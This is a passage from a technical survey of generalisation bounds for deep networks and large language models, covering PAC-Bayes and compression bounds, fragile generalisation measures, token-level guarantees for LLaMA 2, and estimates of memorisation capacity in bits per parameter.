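The sum limits the full network's error rate because that network can be wrong on an image only if at least one of these three things happens. The neighbour step can only loosen the limit, because the held-out images already give the four-fifths network's own error rate, which cannot exceed the first two rates added together. Göring and colleagues include it because it shows whether images of the same class lie close together inside the network.

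The table collects the best bound from each approach.

| Source | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Network covered | Held-out data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | 16.1% (two classes) | – | – | Random cloud | No |
| Lotfi and colleagues | 11.6% | 58.2% | 93.5% | Compressed | No |
| Lotfi and colleagues, prior from part of the data | 1.4% | 16.6% | 40.9% | Compressed | Yes |
| Göring and colleagues | 2.6% | 12.4% | – | Original | Yes |

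The third rate in this sum resembles Zhao's design risk. One network's true error is at most another network's true error plus the rate at which the two disagree. If two training runs mostly agree, a bound on one run's error therefore gives a similar bound on the other's, but establishing the first bound requires labelled examples.

Göring and colleagues also used the separate rates to study double descent. As they widened a ResNet-18, the neighbour classifier's error fell steadily, but its disagreement with the network peaked near the size at which the network could just fit its data. This suggests that the peak in test error arises in the last layer, while the features beneath it improve throughout. In another experiment, they added a penalty that pushed apart the network's internal representations of images of the same class. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, while test accuracy fell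 towards chance.

### Which measures track test error

A bound can be far too large and still rise and fall with test error, as the VC bound did in Burges's experiment with support vector machines. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) by training more than 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying the usual training settings, and computing more than 40 measures for each. Measures of how far the weights can move before the training error rises, including some from PAC-Bayes bounds, tracked the generalisation gap best. Many measures based on the size of the weights tracked it poorly, and some tended to fall as the gap grew.

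Those rankings were averages over many comparisons, which can hide consistent failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) re-examined 24 of the measures through 1.6 million comparisons, grouped by the conditions under which the networks were trained. Every measure had at least one set of conditions in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. Some measures were fairly reliable across 90% of conditions on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, but none was reliable on both SVHN and CIFAR-10. *Position* (2025) also argues that many such measures are fragile.

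No established quantity can replace the VC dimension in structural-risk minimisation and provide a reliable way to choose between large networks. A measure can still be useful within one family of networks and one kind of data where someone has checked it.

### Why no bound can be tight everywhere

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect such failures. It proves that in the over-parameterised setting, no bound calculated from the training set and the trained network can be close to the true risk for every source of data and every training method.

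Suppose that a network has fitted 600 labelled images exactly. In one possible world, it also labels all other images correctly, so its true risk is close to zero. In another, the remaining images have labels with no pattern, so with two labels its true risk is about one half. The 600 images and the network are the same in both worlds, so any number calculated from them is also the same, and it must be either far too high for the first world or too low for the second. A bound may fail on a small share of training sets, but that does not help much when the class of networks can fit every labelling, because exact fits are then as routine with patternless labels as with meaningful ones.

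Including the training method in the calculation does not remove the problem. The paper proves that if a method learns some sources well, no bound for it can be tight for all sources.

None of this contradicts the compression bounds, which are always valid and are informative when the labels follow a rule with a short description. Their success on handwritten digits depends on the digit labels following such a rule as much as on the networks.

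### Wilson's case that the established theory is enough

Wilson concludes from the prior-weighted bounds that large networks were a puzzle only for the parts of learning theory that measure a whole class of functions. On this view, a flexible learner with a soft preference for simple functions can generalise well even if it is not a neural network. Besides the penalised polynomial, Wilson's examples include a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model with no trained features. It fits every CIFAR-10 label even when some are wrong and still predicts reasonably well, much as the networks of Zhang and colleagues did.

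Wilson suggests that extra parameters make a network more flexible and also strengthen its preference for functions with short descriptions. The proposed explanation is that flat solutions, which tolerate changes in many weights, occupy a larger share of the volume of weight space as a network grows, so training is more likely to end in one. Wilson regards structural-risk minimisation as one way to express a soft preference, but notes that people have mostly used it to justify models of intermediate size.

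The logical part of this case is stronger than the empirical part. The random-label experiments do not refute bounds that depend on the trained function, and compression bounds change when the labels are shuffled.

- Wilson cites a 16.6% bound on CIFAR-10 as evidence that these guarantees can be surprisingly tight. That figure comes from a prior trained on part of the data. The paper that reported it, of which Wilson is a co-author, argues that such bounds explain little about learning. Its figure without held-out data is 58.2%.
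- The volume argument leans on the guess-and-check results of Chiang and colleagues. Peleg and Hein later found that gradient descent from a better starting point does much better than guessing, and that extra width helps gradient descent but not guessing.
- A bound computed after training shows that a particular network has a short description. It doesn't predict that training will find such a network, and Wilson calls the reason why larger models are more compressible an open question.
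- The theory works with any prior, so its success depends on choosing one that suits real data. Sterkenburg and colleagues made a similar point about smoothness.

Wilson accepts that neural networks are unusual in other ways, above all in learning their own features. This matters when comparing them with polynomials and Gaussian processes, whose features are normally fixed in advance.

### Guarantees for language models

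The tokens in a language model's training text depend on one another, so the standard bounds count only whole documents as independent examples. Large models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) still gave the first non-vacuous bounds for such models, but only by compressing the models so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text.

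Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, showed that the prior-weighted bound holds with n equal to the number of tokens. Their proof requires only that, given all the earlier tokens, the difference between the loss on the next token and its expected value averages zero, which is a weaker condition than independence. When the loss could be infinite, they cap it by mixing a little uniform guessing into the model's predictions.

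They applied the bound to Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with each weight rounded to 2 bits, on a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. The table splits each guarantee approximately into a penalty, √(2N·ln 2/(2n)) for N weights and n tokens, and the remainder, shown in the last column.

| Parameters | Guaranteed limit on wrong next tokens | Penalty | Error on the text itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 47.5% | 6 points | 41% |
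| 13 billion | 47.9% | 9 points | 39% |
| 70 billion | 58.3% | 20 points | 38% |

The largest model fits the text best but has the weakest guarantee, because the penalty grows faster with model size than the error falls. To check that the bounds reflect more than word frequencies, Lotfi and colleagues computed the same kind of bound for tables of short word sequences. The best table had a guaranteed loss of at most 10.5 bits per token, compared with 7.6 for GPT-2, a small early model. Random guessing has a loss of 15.6.

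The guarantee covers only new continuations of contexts already in the collection, so it is weaker than a bound on the true risk. However, Lotfi and colleagues found that an estimate of the bounded quantity correlated at 97.9% or more with GPT-2 models' results on other tasks.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) tightened the bound in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. Let C be the number of nats needed to describe the model, divided by the number of tokens. The main penalty in the earlier bound was proportional to √C, and theirs is proportional to C, which is much smaller when C is small. With 20 tokens per parameter and 3 bits per weight, C is about 0.1. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the bound guarantees that expected loss exceeds training loss by at most about 1.8 nats per token. Training loss is around 2 nats per token, and guessing uniformly over the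 vocabulary gives about 11.

In this setting C stays constant as models grow, because text and parameters grow together. The smaller penalties shrink, so the guarantee improves slowly with size. Finzi and colleagues also limit the information in a model without counting its parameters. A model can gain information about the text only by training on it, so the total in nats cannot exceed the area between the falling loss curve and the final loss. This area grows roughly as the square root of the amount of text. For the models they tested, which had up to several billion parameters, this limit is looser than the one from parameter counting, but they estimate that it becomes tighter at around 20 to 30 billion parameters.

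*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the internal features a model uses rather than counting its weights. Its bound for the smallest GPT-2 is 14.8 bits per token, which is barely better than guessing and about twice the token-level bound. Its bound for Gemma-2B is better, at 13.6 bits against 18.0 for guessing.

### How over-parameterised are language models?

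How much text each parameter can store helps determine whether a language model has more parameters than it needs to fit its training text exactly. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this by training hundreds of models, with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, on data of increasing size. Some of the data consisted of random tokens, which no general rule can predict, so any success on them must be memorisation. The amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, models memorised until they reached this capacity, then began to generalise and memorised individual examples less.

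Other estimates differ. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test on its own small transformers and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found about 2 bits for synthetic facts when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises the estimates for factual knowledge as 2 to 4 bits.

A model makes the best use of a fixed amount of training computation when it is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. With a final loss of 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, each token contains about 2.9 bits that the model cannot predict, which makes 58 bits per parameter. Since the model's capacity is 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise at most about 6% of what it fails to predict, and it cannot come close to fitting its training text exactly.

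Zhao's networks, by contrast, have 2.4 million parameters, which could hold about 8.5 million bits at 3.6 bits each, while the labels of their 600 digits contain about 2,000 bits. The figure of 3.6 bits comes from a different architecture, but even by the lowest estimate the networks could hold hundreds of times more than the labels contain. The small generalisation gap is therefore much less surprising for a language model that reads its text once than for Zhao's networks.

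Repeating the text increases the share of it that a model could memorise. If a model still processes 20 tokens per parameter but makes ten passes over a smaller collection, the collection has only two distinct tokens per parameter. These contain about 5.8 unpredictable bits, of which the model could in principle memorise about 60%. By this calculation, the model would have enough capacity for the whole collection with about 16 passes. Repetition also gives the model the exposures it needs to use that capacity. Yang and colleagues' models, trained repeatedly on a limited amount of text, began to overfit after 9 to 14 passes, although their ratio of text to parameters differed from the one assumed here.

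Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a small specialised collection of text, can be heavily over-parameterised. A model with 7 billion parameters has 70 for each token in a collection of 100 million, enough by any of these estimates to memorise all of it. A guarantee for fine-tuning has to rely on how little the weights need to change, as Dziugaite and Roy's bound does. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses another late stage, in which a developer trains the model on problems whose answers a program can check.
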